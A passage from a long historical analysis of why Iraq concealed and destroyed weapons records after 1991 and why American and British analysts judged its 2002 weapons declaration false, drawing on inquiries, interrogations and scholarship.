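Iraq went on destroying records long after 1991. When an inspector found the Air Force's list of chemical bombs in July 1998, Saddam set up a committee to remove papers about the old programmes from Iraq's arms factories. The Iraq Survey Group found that General Amin's office, which dealt with the inspectors, oversaw the destruction of spare copies of declared papers and continued to hide other papers that might cause trouble with the UN. An intelligence officer kept a locked box of financial documents that were too valuable to destroy but would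 have been awkward to declare.

Iraq withheld some evidence even when it might have helped its case. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA learned after the invasion that Iraq had hidden papers on how it used and destroyed its Scud missile propellant. The papers could have supported Iraq's account of the destruction, but they would also have revealed that before 1991 Iraq had made its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn. Amin said Iraq withheld the Air Force list because its leaders feared that Iran would use any record of chemical attacks to sue for compensation.

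The loss of records explains why Iraq struggled to answer the inspectors' questions in 2002, but not why it lied in the first place, withheld papers it still had, or kept inspectors out for almost four years. Scholars have proposed four main explanations for that behaviour and can test them against captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, interviews with prisoners and the private papers of Iraqi officials.

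### Deterrence by doubt

Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in its war with Iran. If the UN certified that Iraq had none left, Iran would know it. According to this explanation, Saddam gave up the weapons but left enough uncertainty to make Iran hesitate to attack.

As early as 1992, UN inspectors suggested to the American and British governments that Iraq might be afraid of looking disarmed and weak to Iran, according to *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture at Oxford by the Norwegian political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2023). She has collected the papers of Iraqi weapons scientists and officials.

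The best evidence comes from Saddam himself. FBI agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five "casual conversations" with him in 2004, and the National Security Archive (2009) obtained their reports. After a conversation on 11 June, agent George Piro wrote that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return, as The Spokesman-Review reported. In another note, quoted in Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, Piro wrote that Saddam believed Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran".

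News reports went further than these notes. Fox News, for example, reported that Saddam had let the world believe he had the weapons. In the passages quoted, Piro wrote only that Saddam kept inspectors out so that Iran would not discover Iraq's weaknesses, which could include the poor state of its ordinary army. Saddam also told the FBI, "We destroyed them. We told you," according to the historian Daniel Pipes's Middle East Forum article *About Those Iraqi WMD*.

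The National Security Archive (2013) cautions that Saddam knew he was talking to an American interrogator and may have slanted his answers. He also had reason to emphasize his fear of Iran, because it was a more flattering explanation than having lost control of his own lies.

The captured recordings give little support to the theory of deterrence by doubt. In *The art of coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds "no new evidence" for it. In the recordings that Pauly quotes, Saddam and his advisers talk about ending sanctions and about how much the inspectors already know. The lack of recorded evidence is not conclusive, since Saddam often left sensitive decisions unrecorded, but it means that the case for the theory depends heavily on what he said as a prisoner.

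Deterrence by doubt also fits badly with the declaration, in which Iraq told the world, including Iran, that it had no such weapons. According to the Middle East Forum's summary of the Iraqi Perspectives Project, a Pentagon study, Saddam had wanted others to think he was armed but changed his mind in late 2002, so as "not to give President Bush any excuses to start a war". If so, a wish to keep Iran guessing might explain the years without inspectors, but not Iraq's failure to convince anyone afterwards.

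### What Saddam told his own officials

Saddam also left his own officials unsure. *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes the first two statements below from recordings, and the Iraq Survey Group collected the others from people who worked for him:

| Date | Audience | What Saddam said |
|---|---|---|
| August 1991 | Advisers | "I have given them everything" |
| 1998 | Advisers | "We have nothing; not even one screw" |
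| 2001 | Huwaysh, the minister of military industry | Were there any programmes that Saddam did not know about? |
| Before December 2002 | Generals | He had "something in his hand" |
| Autumn 2002 | Ministers | "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" |
| December 2002 | Generals | Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction |
| March 2003 | Ministers | "Resist one week and after that I will take over" |

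Saddam's announcement in December 2002 that Iraq had no hidden weapon shocked his generals, and he called on other senior officials to confirm it. Tariq Aziz said that Saddam's boasting had led many of the generals to expect such a weapon, and that morale fell quickly when they learned they would have to fight the United States without one. Three months later Saddam confused the matter again by hinting to ministers that he had a plan of his own. The Group thought he probably meant an insurgency.

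Some ministers did not believe the denials. Huwaysh knew of no banned weapons, but in the autumn of 2002 he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, because he could not understand why President Bush would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information. According to the Pentagon study, captured senior officials continued to think for months after the invasion that Iraq might have weapons somewhere. An Iraqi informant could therefore have told a foreign intelligence service in good faith that Saddam probably had such weapons.

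Saddam may not have been certain either. The Iraq Survey Group treats his question to Huwaysh in 2001 as one of several signs that he was still interested in such weapons. Braut-Hegghammer thinks such questions more likely show that he could not keep track of what his scientists were doing. The question fits both readings, and Huwaysh thought Saddam might be testing him.

### The cheater's dilemma

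Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraqi officials had two bad options. If they kept denying past programmes, the sanctions would stay, but admitting to more would prove that their earlier declarations were false, and the sanctions would probably stay for that reason.

According to Braut-Hegghammer, during the 1995 argument over biological weapons Kamil told his colleagues that Iraq had hidden these weapons within its chemical declarations. He said that if Iraq now admitted to them, the inspectors would reopen every file and Iraq would live with sanctions forever. The officials compromised in July 1995 on a partial admission, in which Iraq acknowledged making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Few people would believe that denial, so the compromise damaged Iraq's credibility without closing the file.

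Smaller secrets caused the same trouble. The historian Gudrun Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had declared it, the inspectors would have asked what else was missing. The nuclear scientist Jafar wrote that Iraq had followed principles Aziz devised to limit the damage to its credibility, but that they had the opposite effect: "One cover-up led to another, and another".

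Iraq still faced this dilemma in 2002. Early that year, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. In the correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer examined, officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal details of Iraq's missiles and violate non-proliferation treaties. Nobody objected that it would reveal an active programme. While preparing the December declaration, officials also removed some historical information that Iraq had declared before, because they feared a hostile reader might call it evidence of a violation. Critics could then fairly complain that the declaration was less complete.

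Braut-Hegghammer also describes a principal-agent problem, in which the people giving orders cannot make sure that others carry them out. By early 2003 Iraq's leaders wanted the inspectors to have what they asked for. Amin spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, but some still refused. Other officials had hidden valuable documents in their gardens, some hoping to sell them and others waiting for a change of government.

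Officials had good reason to distrust an order to be open. The Iraq Survey Group found that scientists had to sign statements in 1996 and 1997 promising to hand over any weapons documents, and that the penalty for keeping them was death. Yet in 1998 a court sent an Air Force brigadier to prison, for five to ten years as Amin remembered it, because he had failed to hide the bomb list before inspectors found it. Reporting bad news of any kind was risky. One air defence officer told the Pentagon's researchers that officers at every rank from first lieutenant up lied to their superiors, until the lie reached Saddam.

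The cheater's dilemma explains why Iraq kept lying better than it explains why Iraq started. Iraq's senior weapons scientists recommended full disclosure in 1991, before there was any false declaration to protect, and Kamil overruled them. His decision needs another explanation, such as Iraq's early hope of keeping some of its weapons. Pauly makes a different criticism, that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. He argues that after 1995 foreign governments failed to recognise openness when Iraq offered it, so better-organised disclosure might have achieved little.

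### Protecting Saddam from the inspectors

Concern for his own survival also gave Saddam reason to obstruct the inspectors. He told the FBI that he had used a telephone only twice since 1990 and rarely slept in the same place two days in a row. His guards had also hidden weapons and documents, so UNSCOM's search for the concealment network led to them and their offices. Inspectors looking for old weapons documents could learn where he lived and who protected him.

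A former senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam was convinced the inspectors could pinpoint his position for American bombers. The official said Saddam had guards turn inspectors away from a Baath Party headquarters in late 1998 for this reason, not to hide anything banned. In 2002 and 2003 security officers radioed ahead so that he could avoid the inspectors, and once he left a presidential site by the back gate as they arrived. His fear had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM.

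Iraq's security precautions looked like attempts to hide weapons. Before an inspection, officers took home lists of security staff, war plans and papers about Saddam's family, and brought them back afterwards. They also hid evidence about prisoners and human rights abuses. The army moved air defence equipment around the country to protect it from cruise missiles, and Aziz said it never occurred to the committee in charge that this might look suspicious. An observer who saw trucks or boxes leaving a building before an inspection could not easily tell what was in them.

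Concern for Saddam's safety convincingly explains the confrontations over palaces and security offices from 1996 onwards. It explains much less about 1991, when Iraq was hiding real missiles, warheads and enrichment equipment and UNSCOM had not yet begun to investigate Saddam's guards. It also cannot explain many of the false statements in Iraq's written disclosures, such as its anthrax production figures.

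Saddam did not always act on this fear. In December 2002 he told senior officials to cooperate completely. He ordered the Republican Guard, his best troops, to admit inspectors day or night and to show them even battle plans if they asked. The intelligence service still assigned as many as five minders to each inspector, but Saddam had accepted risks he had refused to take in 1998.

### Expecting punishment whatever Iraq did

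A government's threat works only if the target believes that the government will punish refusal and will not punish compliance. Pauly calls the difficulty of convincing the target of the second part the "assurance dilemma", and argues that American governments never solved it in Iraq.

A simple inequality shows why a harsher threat may not help. A government gains from complying only if:

(chance of punishment if it refuses − chance of punishment if it complies) × harm of the punishment > cost of complying

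Suppose Iraqi leaders thought sanctions were 95 per cent likely to continue if they refused to cooperate and 90 per cent likely if they cooperated fully. If sanctions did 100 units of harm, cooperating would reduce the expected harm by 5 units. A government that expected to lose 10 units by exposing its secrets would refuse. Doubling the harm from sanctions would raise the benefit of cooperating only to 10 units, no more than the expected loss. With the original sanctions, the benefit would rise to 45 units if the leaders came to believe that cooperating would cut the chance of continued sanctions to 50 per cent.

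Saddam's recorded complaints closely follow this logic. In August 1991 he said that Iraq had received "not even a piece of bread" in return for its concessions. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping the Council would lift sanctions at once, but it did not. When Aziz raised the inspectors' new questions about missiles in early 1995, Saddam objected that a file was not closed if people then went looking for its key. In 1998 he told his advisers that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the UN's demands and might spend ten years on the rest without result. The Iraq Survey Group records that he often asked his ministers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors; which do you want?"

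American officials gave him grounds for this view. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The next year Congress made it official policy to remove Saddam's government. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said his strategy could have worked only if the Security Council had been able to lift sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, and that American leaders could not have agreed to this for political reasons.

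Technical disputes increased the distrust. In February 1998 an American test confirmed earlier findings of VX traces on Iraqi warheads, but French and Swiss laboratories got inconclusive results. Iraqi leaders took the episode as proof that UNSCOM was colluding with the United States. Amir al-Sa'adi told the Iraq Survey Group, "We lost faith with UNSCOM after VX".

Kamil's defection is a test of whether Iraq hid information because it feared punishment for each new revelation. If so, it should have become more open once it assumed that its opponents already knew. Within a week of the defection, Amin had listed the secrets that Kamil knew and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Iraq then admitted to far more than it had a month earlier. *Sanctions with Inspectors* says that it disclosed everything on the list, but that is too generous, given what the Iraq Survey Group learned about the anthrax.

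The assurance dilemma does not easily explain the beginning or the end of the story. Saddam decided that honesty would not help him before he had tried it. He was already complaining in August 1991 that concessions brought no reward, when Iraq had handed over only part of its arsenal and was still denying that it had biological weapons.

Pauly acknowledges that the theory fails for 2002, when Saddam readmitted the inspectors although he had no better assurance than before. The inequality may help explain why. An invasion could do perhaps ten times as much harm as sanctions, so reducing its likelihood by even five percentage points would be worth 50 units, and Iraq had much less left to hide. But Saddam may also have been more hopeful than the theory allows. A former senior officer told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam expected the UN to report full cooperation on 27 January and hoped that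 sanctions would then end.

Accounts differ on how seriously Saddam took the danger. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he regarded the air strikes of 1998 as the worst that Western governments were likely to do, but by January 2003 he thought military action was inevitable. Aziz said that a few weeks before the invasion Saddam still expected the Americans to use only their air force. If Aziz was right, Iraq did not do more partly because Saddam underestimated the consequences.

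Many of Saddam's officials had given up by then. At a dinner in Baghdad in February 2003, Blix and ElBaradei urged their hosts to be more forthcoming. Amin replied that war was coming and "nothing you or we can do will stop it", while al-Sa'adi nodded. Some Iraqi scientists had assumed that the inspectors' questions about material balances were only a pretext, and they were surprised when a former American inspector came to ask about the old balances after the war. Saddam may have shared this suspicion. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he believed that the Americans already knew he was disarmed, he would have seen little point in proving it to them.

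The four explanations are compatible and apply best to different years. Iraq began lying in 1991 partly to keep weapons, and by 1995 it faced the cheater's dilemma. Saddam's fear for his safety explains much of the obstruction between 1996 and 1998, and his belief that sanctions would never end helps explain why he stopped cooperating altogether. Deterrence by doubt has the weakest support in the records from the time.

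### Honest disclosures that looked like deceit

After the war, CIA analysts reviewed Iraq's behaviour in a series of studies. They concluded that Iraq's attempts at honesty had made people trust it less. In 1995 Iraq revealed a larger effort to put biological agents into bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks than the UN had suspected. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA found that these disclosures had strengthened Iraq's reputation in the West as a "successful and efficient deceiver".

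The CIA's *Misreading Intentions* (January 2006), as quoted by Time, describes "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency". Analysts did not recognise these moves as a change of policy and took them as further evidence that Iraq could conceal banned programmes. Iraq's habit of cheating until someone caught it, and then giving way, made its new statements hard to accept. The study judged that by late 1995 Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate", in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive.

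In January 2003, during the last inspections, the Iraqi government ordered its arms companies to hand over anything banned, and Amin told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had no such weapons. The commanders set up committees to make sure that no trace of old weapons remained. Officials were also told not to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication. Braut-Hegghammer interprets that order as an attempt by a government with no nerve gas to stay out of trouble. Foreign intelligence services intercepted orders to remove all traces of the old programmes and thought that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors. The wording was consistent with either compliance or concealment, and Iraqi units really had cleared sites to deceive inspectors in the 1990s.

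Al-Sa'adi quoted an Arabic proverb to the Iraq Survey Group: "You overlook many truths from a liar." But Iraq was also still lying about some things, including its anthrax figures and what happened with the VX bombs. The CIA's phrase "for the most part" allows for these exceptions. Experts who rejected Iraq's 1997 biological disclosure were right about its production figures, but they could not tell from the document that Iraq was being truthful about no longer having the weapons.

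## Why analysts and governments presumed the declaration false

Iraq's lies in the 1990s gave foreign analysts good reason to distrust its declaration. The analysts were so wrong partly because they also treated missing records as a sign of hidden weapons and hardly changed their minds when inspectors searched and found none.

### How far the evidence should have moved an analyst

Some invented numbers illustrate how much these mistakes matter. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst should multiply the odds by this ratio:

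chance of seeing the evidence if Iraq has weapons ÷ chance of seeing it if Iraq has none

A government that had hidden its weapons could not show inspectors genuine records of destroying them. A government that had destroyed them in secret and kept few records, as Iraq did in 1991, could not do so either. If missing records are about equally likely in both cases, an analyst who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons should remain 90 per cent sure. An analyst who thinks missing records are three times as likely when weapons are hidden would triple the odds from 9:1 to 27:1 and become about 96 per cent sure.

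Inspectors will find nothing if there are no weapons. If there are weapons, inspectors with a 50 per cent chance of finding them will miss them half the time, so a fruitless search halves the odds that Iraq has weapons, from 9:1 to 4.5:1. Inspectors with a 90 per cent chance will miss them only one time in ten, so a fruitless search cuts the odds to 0.9:1.

| Evidence | Assumption | Belief in hidden weapons, starting from 90% |
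|---|---|---|
| Missing records | As likely after secret destruction as after hiding | 90% |
| Missing records | Three times likelier after hiding | 96% |
| Fruitless inspections | 50% chance of finding weapons that existed | 82% |
| Fruitless inspections | 90% chance of finding weapons that existed | 47% |

Inspectors were much more likely to find a uranium enrichment plant than a few hundred artillery shells, so the same inspections should have reduced belief in a nuclear programme far more than belief in a small chemical stock.

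An analyst who thought Iraq could hide anything would put the chance of a find at zero, so no number of fruitless searches would change the 90 per cent. That position is extreme but consistent. Becoming more confident because a search has failed is inconsistent, because if finding weapons would raise the analyst's belief, finding none has to lower it, at least a little. CIA officers came close to this error in a memorandum about Iraq's supposed biological weapons plants, writing that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The American political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the memorandum in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010).

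### When a government should accuse

How sure a government should be before it accuses another depends on the cost of being wrong. It can accuse a country that has no weapons, at a cost F, or trust a country that has them, at a cost M. If p is the probability that the weapons exist, accusing costs (1 − p) × F on average and trusting costs p × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

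If a missed violation and a false accusation would be equally harmful, the government should accuse when it is more than 50 per cent sure of a violation. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if a missed violation would be nine times as harmful as a false accusation, and rises to 90 per cent if the reverse is true.

The harm done by a false accusation depends on what the government does after making it. Moderate suspicion is enough if the government only asks for tougher inspections, but it should want much better evidence before invading, because a mistake would then do far more harm.

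Charles Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describes President Bush's decision as a choice between these two errors. He writes that the administration considered it more dangerous to assume wrongly that Iraq was unarmed, and he agrees. But the threshold depends on F as well as M, so a large M alone does not settle the question.

Governments could also have let inspections continue. Suppose F is 200 and M is 100, so that the threshold is 67 per cent. A government that is 90 per cent sure should accuse if it has to choose today, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. Now suppose it can first send inspectors who have a 90 per cent chance of finding any weapons. If they find some, it can accuse without risk of error. If they find none, its belief falls to 47 per cent and it should not accuse. It would then be wrong only if the weapons exist and the inspectors missed them. The chance of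 that is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.09 × 100 = 9. Inspecting first is therefore worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 11.

If the search had only a 50 per cent chance of finding weapons, the same government would still be 82 per cent sure after finding nothing and would accuse anyway. It would gain nothing from the search, because no result could change its decision.

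Inspectors who stay in a country can also reduce M, because they make it harder for its government to use or enlarge a hidden stock. If monitoring cut M from 100 to 20, the threshold would rise from 67 to 91 per cent, so even a government that was 90 per cent sure should hold back.

Waiting to invade had drawbacks in early 2003. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, writes that military planners wanted to avoid the hot weather, and that leaders would have struggled to maintain political support for a war for long. These drawbacks were probably small compared with the harm of invading by mistake.

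### What the official inquiries found

The US Senate's intelligence committee, Robin Butler's British inquiry and the Silberman-Robb commission investigated the intelligence in 2004 and 2005. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, published its report in 2016. All four criticised analysts for not testing what they already believed.

The Senate committee found that intelligence officials shared "a collective presumption" that Iraq had banned weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee said this presumption had led officials to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or play down contrary evidence. The committee accepted that analysts could reasonably infer that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but said they did not have enough information to state as a certainty that Iraq "has" them.

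The committee also described a "layering" of judgments, in which analysts built one conclusion on another without carrying the doubts forward. For example, they saw tanker trucks at suspected chemical depots and took them for decontamination vehicles. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and then inferred from those movements that its stockpile had grown. But depots also use tanker trucks to fight fires, so both conclusions depended on a guess about what the trucks were for.

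The Silberman-Robb commission, in its *Case Study*, likewise thought it reasonable to begin with the hypothesis that Iraq was armed, but found that this "hardened into a presumption". Analysts then in effect demanded evidence that Iraq was unarmed. Some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things. When Iraq said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, for instance, they called this a "cover story", although Iraq had declared matching rocket tubes in 1996. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

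The president's daily intelligence briefing made matters worse because its short articles and eye-catching headlines left little room to express doubt. Readers who saw the same subject day after day could also think new evidence was confirming the old, even when every report came from one source.

Analysts were also trying not to underestimate Iraq again. In November 1990 the American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. The commission found that this "humbling discovery" influenced their assessments for the rest of the decade and beyond. In October 1997, six years after the war, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not say whether that period had begun.

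Jervis calls this "overlearning", where people who have recently made a mistake try so hard to avoid repeating it that they are likely to make the opposite one. In another of his examples, a 1998 commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld criticised the agencies for assuming that countries could not adapt imported goods for use in missiles. Analysts took the criticism seriously, which helps explain why they so readily believed that Iraq would adapt the tubes for centrifuges.

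Analysts were right that Iraq could conceal a large programme. But by 1998 inspectors had spent more than seven years searching the country, so the agencies' failure to notice a nuclear programme in 1990 was weak evidence that one could still escape notice.

The inquiries also criticised the agencies for failing to reassess their judgments in early 2003. Butler found it "odd" that British intelligence showed so little interest in what UNMOVIC had failed to find. The inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads that Britain gave them, which partly excuses the agencies, but analysts could have used the results from those leads.

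Britain's Secret Intelligence Service also considered one source credible when he described glass spheres filled with poison gas. Jervis found in the Iraq Inquiry's report that its officers did so even though they had noticed that the spheres closely resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*.

All the inquiries had the benefit of hindsight. As Jervis points out, few people would have cared that analysts were overconfident if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. The analysts' methods would have been just as poor, but probably no one would have appointed a commission to investigate them.

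### Whether better analysis would have changed the conclusion

Jervis argues that better work would have made the agencies less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. In his view, the most reasonable assessment was that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes, a few chemical weapons and possibly some biological ones. He thinks no responsible analyst could have concluded that Iraq had ended its programmes, although many critics assume that careful analysts would have realised it was disarmed.

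Jervis thinks analysts erred mainly because the wrong answer was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had tried to build a nuclear bomb and had obstructed inspectors even though this apparently did him great harm. Analysts interpreted each new report against this background. Jervis suggests that if they had intercepted orders to remove all traces of banned weapons from Canadian bases rather than Iraqi ones, they would rightly have drawn a very different conclusion.

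Analysts who turned out to be right also often judged claims by how plausible they seemed. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". According to Jervis, the bureau found the whole idea unlikely and had not read the evidence more carefully than others.

Jervis thinks analysts made serious mistakes, chiefly that they did not make clear how far their conclusions rested on plausibility, partly because they did not realise it themselves. They also seldom asked what they should be seeing if their theory was correct. A country building centrifuges needs many parts besides tubes, but there was no evidence that Iraq was looking for the other parts. Mobile biological plants would have needed safety measures, which nobody had seen. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers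 around the world to look for information about Iraqi weapons. Those officers were unlikely to report that a well-placed Iraqi had seen nothing, and such a report would probably not have reached the analysts. British intelligence had been more careful in the Second World War. When it heard rumours of a new German weapon, it worded its questions neutrally so that agents would not know which answer it expected.

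Analysts also gave too much weight to evidence that fitted more than one explanation. For example, they thought it suspicious that Iraq bought the aluminum tubes through intermediaries. But sanctions also barred Iraq from importing tubes for ordinary rockets, and it often used front companies even for legitimate goods. The secrecy was about equally likely whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about their purpose.

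Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical weapons in October 2002. Analysts knew that Iraq had once had a large stockpile, they had no inspectors in the country, and a small stock would have been easy to hide. His argument is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because the State Department's bureau had much the same information and concluded that it did not show a revived programme. Jervis suggests that the CIA might have reached a similar view if a different analyst had been in charge of the tubes. He also thinks that without Curveball the agencies would have said little about the scope of the biological programme or the existence of stockpiles. His account therefore implies that better work on the tubes and Curveball could have removed the most alarming claims from the estimate.

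The judgment that the declaration was false had become harder to defend by March 2003. An analyst who began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought the inspections had a good chance of finding them, should no longer have believed that Iraq "probably" had them.

Lower confidence could have changed the decision even if analysts still thought Iraq was probably armed. In the example above, a government with a threshold of 67 per cent should make the accusation at 90 per cent confidence but not at 60. Politicians would still have had to decide how certain they needed to be. Levi (2004), in *Uncertainty and WMD*, criticised members of Congress for suggesting that the choice would have been clear if the agencies had done their work properly. He thought even "immaculate intelligence" would have left them with a difficult decision, and that blaming the agencies was a convenient way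 to excuse their own judgment.

### Whether political pressure shaped the judgment

If Jervis is right, the intelligence agencies made an honest mistake. Others think they gave their governments the answer they wanted.

The Senate committee and the Silberman-Robb commission both found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on weapons. According to the commission, the analysts all said that pressure had not affected their work. But three Democratic senators on the committee thought that officials had put pressure on analysts by making public statements about Iraq and repeatedly asking them to revise their work. The analysts' denials are also weak evidence, because people may not notice that pressure has influenced them or may be ashamed to admit it. According to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic study of American intelligence on Iraq's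 nuclear programme, neither inquiry examined how politicians had used the intelligence. The Senate committee did not publish a report on that subject until 2008.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists several signs of pressure during 2002. Vice President Dick Cheney repeatedly visited the CIA, and officials demanded to see raw reports. The agencies wrote the October estimate unusually fast, and it contained an unusual number of dissents. Political appointees at the Pentagon set up their own intelligence unit. Carnegie cautioned that the change in the assessments suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

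FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011), an essay from an American foreign policy institute, makes a stronger case, arguing that analysts were open about how little they knew until mid-2002, then came under pressure to support the administration's policy. For example, no earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but in October the agencies estimated 100 to 500 tons. They had no new information to justify the higher figure, which they took from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War. Three days after Congress received the estimate, the CIA published a version without the phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked its conclusions as opinions.

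Daniel Pruce, a press officer at the British prime minister's office, suggested issuing the September dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee because this would make it "more interesting to the media". He also wanted to emphasise that unsupported assertions in the text came from intelligence. This is good evidence that officials used the authority of the intelligence services to persuade the public, but it does not show that they changed what the analysts believed.

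Jervis began his research expecting to find that pressure explained the error, but he changed his mind. He explained why in his book and in a 2010 exchange with the writer Thomas Powers in The New York Review of Books. Analysts had formed most of their views before the pressure began. The CIA, for example, decided in the spring of 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. Jervis also wrote that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. In the American government, the State Department's bureau and Air Force intelligence dissented on important points, although they belonged to departments with a direct stake in policy.

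Jervis's best evidence comes from the CIA's work on terrorism, where the administration clearly did apply pressure. Officials wanted the agency to confirm that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency refused, and its head of analysis, Jami Miscik, threatened to resign over it. Jervis asks why analysts who resisted pressure on terrorism would have given in to it on weapons.

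Powers replied that Jervis had missed the obvious explanation, which was that the White House needed a frightening estimate to persuade Congress to authorise war, and the CIA produced one. Powers said the estimate was wrong on every point. He disputed the claim that foreign intelligence services agreed, citing German warnings about Curveball and a French ambassador's statement that there had been no evidence of a secret weapons programme. He also argued that, as a general rule, the CIA does what the president wants on any issue the president takes seriously.

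The rule is too simple, because the CIA did not give the president what he wanted on al-Qaeda. Powers acknowledged that George Tenet had repeatedly stopped the administration from citing the claims about uranium from Niger. But Powers was right to question how much the agreement of foreign services proves, since some of them relied on the same sources and some were less confident than the Americans.

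The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction also predated the Bush administration. Pollack's *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* points out that American agencies already thought in the late 1990s that Saddam was aggressively pursuing them. President Clinton was then trying to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians, and a growing Iraqi threat was unwelcome to him.

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* suggests that American intelligence on Iraq had been politicised since 1991. With the Soviet threat gone, the Pentagon needed new enemies to justify its budget. Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, joked that year that he was "running out of villains". Iraq became the model for the regional wars that American forces prepared to fight, and by the mid-1990s Washington was committed to removing Saddam. In that climate, according to the study, nobody considered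 that the nuclear inspections might have succeeded. This may help explain why analysts seldom questioned the belief that Iraq was armed. But it cannot easily explain why their wording became so much firmer between 2000 and 2002, since the climate had lasted a decade.

Reviewers whose work the CIA later published thought that policymakers had mostly deferred to the intelligence agencies on weapons. They found it ironic that policymakers had accepted the mistaken technical intelligence but paid little attention to accurate warnings about Iraq after Saddam.

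Pressure best explains what happened in the last months before the war. Jervis accepts there was "politicization late in the day", when analysts realised that war was coming and stopped examining the evidence seriously. FPRI adds that the agencies had published their conclusions and could not revise them without publicly admitting a mistake. It also reports that one of Tyler Drumheller's subordinates at the CIA asked for a meeting about new information from Iraq's foreign minister, who had said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological plants. A colleague refused and told the subordinate, "It's time you learn it's not about intelligence anymore."

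### Whether leaders had already decided on war

Some historians think that President Bush had decided to remove Saddam long before Iraq submitted its declaration, and that the intelligence therefore made little difference. Stieb (2023) reviews twenty years of this debate in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*

The historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials involved, argues that Bush was still undecided about invading Iraq in the autumn of 2002. In his account, Bush threatened Iraq and sent inspectors back to see whether it would disarm peacefully, and he accepted that Saddam might stay in power for the time being. Leffler dates the decision to January 2003, after Iraq had failed to cooperate fully.

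The scholar Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had "irrevocably committed itself" to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, though it had not yet made a formal decision. He notes that officials hardly ever debated whether an invasion was wise. Others date the decision to the spring or summer of 2002.

Ahsan Butt goes further and argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for overwhelming power after the September 2001 attacks, and chose Iraq because it was weak and isolated. On this view, Iraq could have done nothing to prevent the war. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, says that concern about weapons was not even a major reason for the invasion. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that he doubted it was the main reason.

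New documents have not resolved the disagreement. In October 2001, Blair told Bush they needed "to deal with Saddam" and could devise a strategy for a later date. Butt reads this as an early agreement to go to war, while Leffler sees only a rough timetable for pressuring Iraq. Leffler also relies heavily on the memories of officials who have an interest in saying they tried to avoid war. But the troops who invaded carried protection against chemical weapons, and the intelligence agencies were astonished when searchers found none. The belief in Iraqi weapons was therefore genuine, even if leaders also had other reasons for war.

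Stieb suggests, as a compromise, that officials were so pessimistic about inspections that they had in effect decided on war. He thinks the administration set the standard for success so high that failure was almost certain. Jervis similarly finds no evidence that Bush or Blair believed Iraq could be disarmed while Saddam was in power. They also did not try to assure Saddam that he would survive if he gave up his weapons. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that diplomatic options remained when the invasion began, and that "military action was therefore not a last resort".

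This compromise fits the events of early 2003 well. Leaders who thought Saddam would never disarm had no reason to want a test he might pass. The compromise also explains why Blair was calling the declaration false before the JIC had discussed it. But a decision by Bush or Blair cannot explain why analysts had believed since the 1990s that Iraq had banned weapons. Even if the decision came early, the analysts' judgment still mattered, because both governments relied on it to win support for the war.

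### Whether attacking an innocent country can be rational

In all three explanations, the invasion resulted from a mistake or some hidden purpose. The Yale political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that a rational government could have attacked Iraq even though Iraq had no weapons.

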